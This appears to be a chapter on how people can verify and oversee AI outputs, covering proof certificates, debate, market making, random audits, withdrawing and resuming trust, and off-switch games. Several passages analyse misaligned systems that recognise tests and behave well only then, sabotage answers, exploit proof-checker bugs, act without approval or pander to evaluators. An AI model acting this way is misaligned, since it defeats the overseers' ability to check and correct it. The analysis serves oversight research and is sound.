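*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the questioning of a model as a proof in rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a single round passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the round incorrectly. Suppose a wrong answer survives each round half of the time, and a right one survives 95% of the time, failing only when the evaluator makes a mistake. If the evaluator accepts only answers that survive every round, then at even odds and the usual stakes, one or two rounds are worth nothing, three are worth 0.18, and six are worth 0.34. After that the value falls, because additional rounds mostly reject right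 answers. These figures hold only if the rounds are independent, which they wouldn't be if the evaluator kept rewording one question.

A consistency check uses different questions whose answers must fit together. If an AI system reports that a company's costs rose by 12%, an evaluator can open new sessions and ask for each department's costs in both years, then add them up. A system that invented the 12% would have trouble producing departmental figures that match it. The sessions have to be separate, or the system can adjust the later answers to fit the earlier one.

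Stable mistakes limit what a consistency check can do. A system that has misread the accounts may misread them the same way every time, and a deceptive one may have prepared a coherent story. If right answers pass the check 95% of the time, invented ones 10% of the time and stable mistakes always, then at even odds and the usual stakes the check is worthless once about 15% of the wrong answers are stable mistakes. An inconsistency is more informative because it proves that at least one answer is wrong, although it may not show which.

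Predictions that the evaluator can test soon are often better, because they let an AI build a track record from knowledge the evaluator can't check directly. The agent that deleted the lock might predict that 10,000 simultaneous payments will produce no duplicate records. The programmer, who expects duplicates, gives that result a 10% chance if the agent is wrong and, allowing for a faulty test, a 90% chance if the agent is right. A successful prediction then multiplies the odds that the agent is right by nine, and two independent successes multiply them by 81. A prediction that the program will still start would add almost no evidence, because it would probably come true either way.

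The evaluator should write the prediction down beforehand, and should also choose what to test, because a system that picks its own predictions can stick to safe ones. A misaligned agent could also predict well, so the test has to look for the harm the programmer fears, which here is corrupted payments.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A certificate is evidence that lets the evaluator confirm an output without trusting its source. If a model reports the factors of a long number, anyone can multiply them together and compare the result with the original number. Wrong outputs almost never pass such a check. If right outputs pass 90% of the time and wrong ones pass one time in a thousand, passing raises the probability that an output is right from 10% to 99%.

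Mathematicians can get certificates for much harder claims from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel, the part of the program that verifies each step, applies the same rules whether the proof came from a famous mathematician, a language model or a model trying to deceive its users.

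By late 2026, evaluators were responding this way to some of the most surprising outputs AI had produced. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square table of numbers. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a polynomial. The proofs show that no method can achieve this for the permanent, which has a very similar formula. Both proofs came with Lean versions, which certify them well beyond the usual standard for a journal paper, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

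A certificate can keep evaluators from rejecting a correct output because it looks wrong. One example is OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found much of the paper unclear and called its central construction "alien craziness". Her husband published her comments in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, and added that apparently no human yet understood the proof. Without the proof's Lean certificate, an evaluator might reasonably have taken the muddled writing as a sign of error.

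The record so far supports relying on these certificates. In November, a mathematician used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had needed retraction. The lack of a certificate is much weaker evidence against a result, since plenty of correct mathematics doesn't have one.

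### What the proof checker leaves to people

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, stress that a certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean fails to exclude zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would do little harm, because Lean would reject every attempt to prove the false statement.

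A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 minus 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement was true.

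Mismatches also happen without intent to deceive. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For example, a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with a Lean certificate for one of its corollaries. An evaluator who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought the certificate covered the conjecture.

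Reading the statement can be a lot of work. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports that its author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked them all. Reading the statement is still far less work than reading the proof, and people are better placed to do it because only they know what they meant to ask. The programmer whose agent made the payments service faster for the wrong kind of traffic had the same problem with an ordinary request.

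A computer-checked proof of a theorem may not support the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is still true. But anyone who wanted to reuse the method in the written proof would need to check it separately.

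Lean itself could also have faults. Aaronson mentions past bugs in the kernel that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends different precautions depending on whether the proof comes from you, from someone you trust or from someone who may be trying to trick you. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, is built for the last case. The evaluator supplies the theorem's statement and a list of permitted assumptions, and Comparator checks whether the submitted proof establishes that statement from those assumptions. It can also run a second, separately written kernel, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in both.

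Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that believing a Lean-verified claim is still an appeal to authority, since the reader hasn't understood the proof. This is true, but the authority is now a small program rather than the model. Many people have inspected the program, and it applies the same rules to every proof, so an evaluator can rely on it without knowing anything about a new model's aims. Running it may require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

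### Two systems arguing

Most AI outputs cannot be formally proven correct. For example, nobody can write a formal statement of "this is the right treatment" that a computer could prove. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such cases in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the evaluator decides which made the better case. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend when the opponent knows as much as the liar.

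Suppose a system reports the total of 1,024 expense receipts, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The system must then give a separate total for each half of the receipts. If the two halves add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent disputes that one. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt. The evaluator has then checked the original total by doing ten small sums and reading one receipt.

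In 2023 and 2024, three research groups compared debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the evaluator questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes their results. People and language models judged less accurately under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. These results matter in practice because questioning a single model is much like questioning a consultant.

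More recent work supports debate for human evaluators. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions whose answers the evaluators couldn't already know, so any gain had to come from the debate. People became more accurate, especially those who had started out unsure, and their judgements were more reliable when they ended up highly confident. Results for weaker language models in the same role ranged from clear improvements to declines. Companies that replace human evaluators with weaker models to save money therefore can't assume that debate will work as well.

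Debate also succeeds less often as the debaters get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

The method for checking receipts works because the opponent knows which half is wrong. But in a 1,024-step argument that a drug is safe, the opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false without knowing which step fails. If it has to guess, it will pick the faulty step about once in 1,024 tries. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An evaluator can't tell whether such an argument is correct by whether it survives a debate. Accepting every long, tangled argument that the opponent can't refute would mean accepting false ones, and rejecting them all would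 mean losing true ones as well.

Two copies of one model that debate each other won't expose a mistake they share. True evidence can also mislead if a debater frames it cleverly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can verify the right claim and still leave the evaluator with an interpretation that one system chose for strategic reasons. For instance, a person might correctly conclude that a drug has a certain side effect but come away far too worried about it.

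In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems work together, instead of competing, to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker evaluator can check. This avoids rewarding persuasion, but the evaluator then depends on both systems to identify the points that matter.

### Paying for arguments that change a prediction

Debate usually covers only two positions. Market making, a method the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, can include any argument that might change the evaluator's mind. One model, the predictor, estimates what the evaluator will eventually conclude. A second model, the adversary, looks for the argument that will change this prediction the most. The predictor then updates its prediction, and the adversary looks for another argument. After many rounds, the evaluator reads all the arguments and gives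 a final answer. Training rewards the predictor for matching that answer and the adversary for how much each of its arguments changes the prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a contract clause is enforceable. The predictor starts at 0.7. The adversary cites a judgment against such clauses, and the prediction drops to 0.3. In the next round, the adversary can change the prediction most by pointing out that a higher court overturned that judgment, which raises the prediction to 0.8. If no further argument changes it, the evaluator would settle on 0.8 after hearing everything. A well-trained predictor should give 0.8 at the start, so the developer can discard the adversary and use the predictor alone.

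Even if this method works perfectly, it finds only what the evaluator would believe after hearing the arguments, and people can end up believing a falsehood when the refutation is too hard for them to follow. The adversary must also maximize only its reward in the current round, because one that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more rewards. Critics have also objected that the adversary earns nothing once the predictor is always right. It might do better by varying its arguments at random, and the predictor's predictions would then never settle.

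*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with no human evaluator. The same language model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and its last answer was compared with its first. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 17 points for Llama 70B and by 14 for Qwen 8B. But two open models from OpenAI did slightly worse on four of the five tests. The experiment assumed that both roles acted in good faith, so it shows that arguing with itself can help a model, but not whether the method would restrain a dishonest one.

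*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea beyond yes-or-no questions. It starts from a flaw in paying for information based on how useful it seems when it arrives. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and a seller knows one fact that raises the chance to 40% and another that then lowers it to 20%. The first fact alone seems more valuable than both together, so the seller earns more by hiding the second. Human ratings of AI outputs can create the same incentive to leave out context.

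Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection protocol lets a buyer's AI agent gather information about a claim before paying for it. The agent can invite others to sell facts that would help it assess the claim, then invite offers of information about those facts, down to a fixed depth. It makes the deepest purchases first and keeps everything it has bought for later decisions. For example, suppose someone can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes. The facts for sale are that rice is unhealthy, that raw legumes are toxic and, at a deeper level, that boiling removes the toxins. An agent that remembers the deeper fact eats boiled legumes, while one that used it only to choose between the other two facts and then forgot it would settle for rice. They prove that, before the offers are known, a buyer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which each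 decision uses only information already paid for.

The protocol suits facts that sellers already have. For training AI models, the same paper proposes a related mechanism that generalizes market making. Copies of a model add information one at a time until no copy expects to gain by adding more. The evaluator then rewards each contribution according to how much it improved the decision, judged using all the information revealed by the end. A misleading claim earns little if a later copy can profit by exposing it.

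Having copies of an AI challenge each other's claims can fail when a true claim is hard to defend. Suppose the claim would improve a decision, an easy objection seems to refute it, and answering the objection takes effort that outweighs the improvement by 100 to 1. No copy will make that effort, so the objection would win, and the copy that could make the claim keeps it to itself. Hidden knowledge is often this hard to defend. An output that looks wrong and takes weeks to justify may be correct, and an evaluator who always demands a full justification will seldom hear of such cases.

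### Random audits

Nobody can challenge every output thoroughly, but an evaluator can check some of them at random. Suppose a counterparty gains g whenever a bad output passes and loses c whenever someone catches it. If the evaluator audits a share q of outputs and an audit always finds the fault, the counterparty expects

(1 − q)g − qc

from each bad output. This is zero or less when

q ≥ g / (g + c).

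If the penalty for being caught is nine times the reward for getting a faulty output accepted, auditing one output in ten removes the AI's incentive to submit faulty work, provided it can't predict which outputs will be audited. If audits find only half of the faults, evaluators need to audit one output in five. If audits find fewer than one fault in ten, even auditing every output isn't enough.

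Larger payment requests need more frequent audits, because the gain g grows with the sum requested while the penalty c may not. With c fixed at 9, raising g from 1 to 100 raises the share of requests that must be audited from 10% to about 92%. An evaluator who audits 10% of requests regardless of size therefore audits too few of the largest ones.

This reasoning fits a supplier who weighs profits against fines, but it less clearly fits a trained model. A failed audit doesn't change how a model behaves after training ends. A model with aims of its own might behave like the supplier so that people keep using it, but a single large enough gain could then outweigh any penalty.

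The formula can apply during training whether or not the model fears anything. If training gives a reward of g for a bad output that passes and a penalty of c for one that an audit catches, the average reward for a bad output is the same expression as before. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more common, so it will tend to make bad outputs rarer if good ones earn more than this average. Training needs enough caught examples, and the model must not be able to tell audited cases from the others. Otherwise, the model may learn to behave well only when an audit is likely.

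The evaluator can also ask the developer for a guarantee, like the ones Akerlof lists for used cars. A guarantee gives the developer a reason to prevent bad outputs, whatever the model is like.

These incentives don't prevent honest errors, since a system that is already trying to get the answer right can't be deterred from a mistake it doesn't know about. Audits are still useful because they catch some errors and show how common the rest are. If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong and each wrong output causes a loss of 4, a reliable audit of one output saves 0.08 on average. When an audit costs more than that, the evaluator should audit only enough outputs to keep the 2% estimate up to date.

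## When to stop relying on the system, and how to resume

An evaluator can withdraw when audits and other challenges go badly, or when they can't run enough of them to reach a conclusion. Withdrawing means not acting on a class of the system's outputs until the system meets stated conditions.

A programmer who withdraws from relying on an AI agent for payment code uses none of its patches to that code, even those that look fine, whereas one who rejects a single patch may still use the next. Withdrawal needs a plan for resuming use, unlike a permanent decision to limit the agent to writing documentation. The agent also doesn't have to be switched off. It can keep writing patches that nobody uses, and the programmer can still learn from them.

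### When a dealer stops trading

Share dealers also withdraw. Glosten and Milgrom showed that the spread can become so wide that trade ends. In the earlier example, an asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and a fraction m of customers know which. To break even, the dealer must ask 50(1 + m) and bid 50(1 − m).

That example assumed that uninformed customers would trade at any price, in which case the market never closes. Suppose instead that they will pay at most 15 above the asset's average value, or accept at most 15 below it. They will then buy at 65 or less, which the dealer can afford only if

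50(1 + m) ≤ 65, or m ≤ 0.3.

If 35% of customers are informed, the dealer has to ask 67.50, and the uninformed customers leave. Anyone who still wants to buy must know that the asset is worth 100, so the dealer would lose money at any price below that. At 100, informed customers have nothing to gain. The same thing happens to the bid, and trade stops.

Once a market closes, the dealer has no more trades to learn from, so Glosten and Milgrom conclude that it stays closed until the informed customers go away or their information gets out another way. Trade stops in the market with 35% informed customers, even though the dealer would have learned faster there than in the market with 20%. About 20 customers would be enough, on average, to make the dealer 99% sure of the value when 35% are informed, compared with about 60 when 20% are.

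A dealer who could bear some early losses might reopen the market. If 35% of customers are informed, a dealer who asks 65 and bids 35 loses 2.50 on average on the first trade. Once customers have made two more purchases than sales, the dealer's estimate is about 81 and the break-even ask is about 90. Uninformed customers will then pay up to 96, so the dealer can make about 6 on the next purchase. Competition prevents this, because rivals who saw the same trades would ask 90, and the first dealer would never recover the early losses.

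Glosten and Milgrom therefore suggest giving a dealer some monopoly power in return for keeping the spread within limits. *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* (Glosten, 1989) develops the idea. Competing dealers expect zero profit on every trade, whereas a monopolist averages profits across trades, so it can offer a more liquid market when many trades are based on private information. An evaluator is closer to the monopolist, because they benefit later from what they learn by using a doubtful system now.

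### The flash crash of May 2010

Dealers withdrew on a large scale on May 6, 2010. At about 2:40 p.m., the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in five minutes. It recovered over the next ten minutes, but as it did, the prices of hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less. Staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their joint findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. An SEC adviser described the investigation in a speech a few weeks later (Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*).

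That morning, buy orders covered about 100,000 E-Mini contracts. By 2:40, while one firm was selling 75,000 contracts, buy orders had fallen to 15,000 contracts, and about four minutes later to roughly 1,000. The spread stayed narrow even as prices fell, so anyone watching only the spread would have missed the trouble.

Firms that had stopped trading told investigators that they had reached their risk limits and couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real. An evaluator has much the same difficulty when an output looks wrong. Caution also had a cost. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose more than 25% in the next five minutes, so anyone willing to buy at the first of those prices would have had a bargain.

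Berman thought part of the problem was that many firms had their own rules for pausing, which took effect at different times and in different ways. The exchanges later began a trial in which they all paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Departments that share an AI system could also use a common rule, because the company is only partly protected if the accounts department stops trusting an agent's invoices while the warehouse keeps shipping goods based on them.

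### How to start again

Stopping protects the evaluator but also cuts off much of the evidence about the system, so a rule for stopping needs a rule for resuming. Suppose that after a bad week, an evaluator thinks a system's accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 50%. The average is 72.5%, below the 80% needed to break even if accepting a correct output gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 4. Accepting one more output would lose 0.375 on average. An evaluator who looks only one output ahead will therefore never use the system again, and will never find out how accurate it was.

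Suppose the evaluator tries the system on 20 tasks with a tenth of the usual stakes, checks every result and resumes if there are no more than three errors. The trial loses 0.75 on average, not counting the cost of checking. The good system would pass 98% of the time and the bad one about once in 800 attempts. Being able to resume is worth about 37 over the next 100 outputs at full stakes, so the trial, like the dealer's first few trades, is worthwhile even though each output in it loses money on average.

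Higher accuracy thresholds need longer trials. A system that is wrong 20% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting 14 outputs right in a row. To be equally confident that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299 right outputs in a row.

The system may behave well only while the stakes are small, so the evaluator can raise them in steps, for example from payments of $100 to $1,000 and then $10,000, and confirm that each payment was sound before approving the next. A system that behaves well until the top step can still steal $10,000, but only once.

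Questions with known answers are safer still, because nobody acts on the results. But a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a misaligned system spoils one answer in ten when it doesn't think it is being tested. If it never recognises tests, it has about one chance in 38,000 of getting through 100 questions without spoiling any. If it recognises 97% of the questions as tests, the chance is 74%. A perfect score would then multiply the odds that the system is aligned by only about 1.35, even if an aligned system always got full marks. Evaluators should therefore take test questions from real past cases, keep the original format and mix them with current work.

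The evaluator can also run the system in parallel with people who do the same work without seeing its answers. This adds the least work during a withdrawal, when people have to do the task anyway. Suppose the people are right 90% of the time and the system 95%, on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree on 140, and the system will be right on 95 of those. The evaluator can find 45 of the system's 50 errors by investigating only the disagreements. Both were wrong in the other five cases, and there would be more of these if people and the system tended to make the same mistakes. Parallel use also shows how often the system was right when its output looked wrong. But good results in parallel don't prove that the system will behave the same way when people act on its answers, because it may detect whether they do.

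### Would an informed system accept a veto?

An evaluator can stop relying on a system only if the system lets them. An agent with access to a company's bank account might make a payment without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have a reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action's value to the human may be negative, and switching off has a value of zero.

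*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob should still ask, but the advantage is much smaller, because booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5.

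The argument assumes that Rob wants only what is good for Alice but isn't sure what that is, that Alice refuses exactly when the booking would be bad for her, and that asking takes no time or effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that under these conditions asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who is only partly rational, and show that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

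People's mistakes weaken the case for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Neth shows that even rare mistakes can matter. Let ε be the probability that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really wants. In the second hotel example, asking is worth

40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. A confident Rob would then book without asking. In the experiments described earlier, people overrode 11% to 21% of an AI's right answers. Those were mostly questions of fact, not of preference, but a system that expected a similar error rate from its evaluator would have little reason to wait for approval when it was already confident.

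Neth also questions whether an AI would want to learn Alice's answer. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, or that might reason badly about what it learns, could prefer not to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise another problem with their own game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. Making the robot less certain of its aims strengthens its incentive to ask, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for more general beliefs and kinds of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

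The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

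| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where she risks a crash, and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Always asking does worse because she can't tell which kind of code the AI is asking about, so on version 1.0 she also blocks legacy code that would have worked.

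If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly every time, for an average of 2, and the AI could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the human without loss. Partial improvements in communication or in what the human knows can make the AI ask less often. In one of their examples, telling the human her exact version number raises the best average from 1 to 1.33, but the AI then asks only half as often. In another, letting the AI send one extra message takes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

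These results assume that the AI and the human have the same aims, and an evaluator usually can't be sure of that. In the file example, insisting on a veto costs 0.75 per request if the AI is aligned. Let D be the average loss that the veto prevents if it isn't. With α as the alignment probability, the veto is worth keeping when

(1 − α)D > 0.75α.

If α is 0.9, the veto is worthwhile only if D is more than 6.75. A crash in this example does less damage than that, so the evaluator could let the AI delete files without asking. An agent that can empty a bank account could do far more damage, so the veto is worthwhile there.

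An AI may also accept a veto for reasons other than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game*, which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the agent's willingness to ask comes from the rewards it has learned. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes weighting deference and access to the off switch so heavily that no gain on the task could outweigh them. He proves that an agent with these priorities would accept being switched off in the partially observable game. It would also accept mistaken vetoes, so evaluators would still lose some value when they refused good actions. Developers would also have to make sure that training produced those priorities.

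### Three grounds for withdrawal

The conditions for resuming depend on why the evaluator stopped relying on the system. One reason is a low alignment probability, perhaps because the developer has disclosed a serious fault in the system's training. On yes-or-no questions, an evaluator who wants a guarantee should ignore the system if α is one half or less. A good trial doesn't help much, since a misaligned system might do well in it on purpose. The evaluator needs either a changed system, with independent evidence that the change worked, or a certificate for each output. These correspond to the two ways Glosten and Milgrom's market can reopen, either because the informed customers leave or because their information arrives from another source.

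Repeated unexplained surprises are a weaker reason to stop relying on the system, and their strength as evidence depends on how many ordinary outputs came with them. Suppose a reliable system produces an unexplained surprise in 2% of its outputs and a faulty one in 10%, and the evaluator starts with a 1% probability that the system is faulty. Three surprises in 20 outputs raise that probability to 23%, but three in 100 lower it to about 0.03%. In the first case, a short pause gives someone time to investigate. If the surprising outputs turn out to be right, the system may have improved beyond what the evaluator can follow, and the evaluator should resume relying on it and expect more surprises.

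An evaluator is right to stop relying on a system, even with no reason to suspect it, if a single failure could cause a loss too large to bear. Suppose each approval has a 99.5% chance of gaining 1 and a 0.5% chance of losing 100, all the money the evaluator started with. Each approval gains 0.495 on average, but over 200 approvals there is a 63% chance of at least one such loss. Waiting for a longer record is seldom practical, because it takes about 30,000 outputs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Making the loss smaller is usually easier. If the bank holds large transfers for a day and the evaluator can check and cancel them in that time, the agent can resume making them.

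## What the evaluator's reactions teach the system

Companies train models on the ratings people give, so an output that an evaluator rejects can become training data for the next version. An evaluator's response can therefore be right for one output but wrong as a policy, because training changes the system to suit how evaluators respond.

Of every 1,000 outputs from the system that is right 95% of the time, 125 look wrong to the evaluator. At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, the evaluator should reject all 125, although 95 of them are right. If the developer counts every rejection against the output and trains the model until nothing it produces looks wrong, training at best replaces the 30 errors that the evaluator caught with right answers. But if each question has only one right answer, training also replaces the 95 right answers that looked wrong with wrong answers that look better.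 The evaluator then approves everything, but the system is right only 88.5% of the time, down from 95%.

The same ratings could have improved a weaker system. If only 600 of 1,000 outputs were right, 240 of the 400 errors would look wrong, and so would 60 of the right answers. Training could then raise accuracy to 78%. With these figures, rating by appearance stops helping once the system is right about 86% of the time. Real training doesn't go this far, and an essay or a patch usually has more than one good version, so the damage would probably be smaller.

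### Why rational readers get slanted news

Newspapers face a similar pressure from their readers. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that this pressure can slant the news even when readers want only the truth and owners want only profit.

In one of their examples, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a supposed way of releasing nuclear energy at around room temperature. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgement, much as the accountant lost trust in the system that flagged her supplier. So a newspaper that cares about its reputation will hesitate to print the story, even if it believes the evidence.

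In their model, each question has two possible answers. Readers assign a probability θ, which is at least one half, to the answer they expect. An excellent source always knows the truth and prints it. An ordinary source gets a signal that is right with probability π, which is higher than θ, and then chooses what to print. Readers can't tell which kind of source they have.

Suppose the expected answer is correct 80% of the time (θ = 0.8) and an ordinary source's signals are correct 90% of the time (π = 0.9). Over 1,000 questions, an excellent source, which is always correct, would give the expected answer 800 times. If an ordinary source reported its signals unchanged, it would give the expected answer 740 times (720 of them correctly) and the unexpected one 260 times (180 correctly). A reader who started with an even chance that the source was excellent would therefore raise that estimate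 to 52% after an expected report and lower it to 43% after an unexpected one.

The ordinary source can protect its reputation by printing the expected answer 800 times as well. To do that, it has to go against its own signal on 60 of the 260 occasions when the signal is unexpected. In general, the share of unexpected signals it misreports is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π],

which is 23% here. The share rises as readers' expectations become firmer and falls as the source's information improves.

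Since the source doesn't know which of its signals are wrong, about 42 of the 60 it misreports were right. Its accuracy drops from 90% to about 88%. It gains nothing in reputation either, because its reports now have the same mix as an excellent source's, so readers can't infer its quality from them. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that if excellent sources are rare and the slant persists, a rule requiring honest reports would benefit the source and leave readers no worse off. A promise of honesty wouldn't be enough, because readers who believed it would again think better of the source when it agreed with them, which would give it a reason to slant.

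The slant also makes expected answers from the ordinary source less reliable. They are now right 92% of the time, down from 97%. Unexpected answers are still right 69% of the time, but there are fewer of them.

Later feedback on the truth reduces the slant. An excellent source in this model is never wrong, so a single exposed error shows that a source is ordinary. Suppose readers start with an even chance that the source is excellent, the source shares their expectations about the answer, and its reward is proportional to their final belief in its excellence. The slant in the example then disappears if readers learn the truth at least 30% of the time, or about 49% if θ rises to 0.85. Consistent with this pattern, the paper finds that local sports columnists, whose predictions the next game will test, don't favour their home teams excessively.

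Competition can help too, because a rival that knows the truth may expose a slanted report. But the rivals have to be independently owned, because any number of rivals owned by one company can leave the slant in place. By the same reasoning, an evaluator shouldn't expect much protection from several models that one developer has trained on the same ratings.

### Yes men and cautious managers

A source can also have reasons to conform when nobody doubts its quality. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's opinion of their work. Suppose a manager wants an analyst to estimate a project's cost carefully, so he offers her a bonus if her figure is close to his own rough estimate. Careful work brings her figure closer to the truth, and usually closer to his, so the bonus encourages effort. But if she finds the project will cost £10 million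 and has heard that he expects £8 million, she has a reason to report a figure nearer £8 million.

A firm may do better to drop a bonus and accept less effort in return for honest figures. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

*When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) considers managers who know more than their shareholders but care about today's share price. In a simple version, the market thinks expanding at home is 70% likely to be better than expanding abroad, and everyone knows the manager's private information is right 80% of the time. If the market assumes he follows his information, it will think a decision to expand at home is 90% likely to be right, and a decision to expand abroad only 63%. A manager whose information favours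 going abroad can therefore raise the share price by expanding at home.

The three mechanisms need different remedies. The newspaper wants readers to think it is excellent, so independent evidence of its quality would give it less reason to slant. Such evidence wouldn't help the manager, since the market already knows how good his information is and penalizes the decision itself. Competition may not help either, because Brandenburger and Polak show that the market's prejudice can survive however many informed firms face similar decisions. The analyst conforms because her boss uses agreement to measure effort, so he needs another way to tell whether she has done the work.

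Even an adviser who largely shares the evaluator's aims may pander, giving the evaluator what they already expect instead of what the adviser knows. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants the best project to go ahead but gives no weight to what the decision-maker could gain by rejecting them all. If rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the decision-maker, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even when both sides would prefer another. The agent that proposed deleting a lock, for example, might learn to suggest a weaker change that the programmer would approve.

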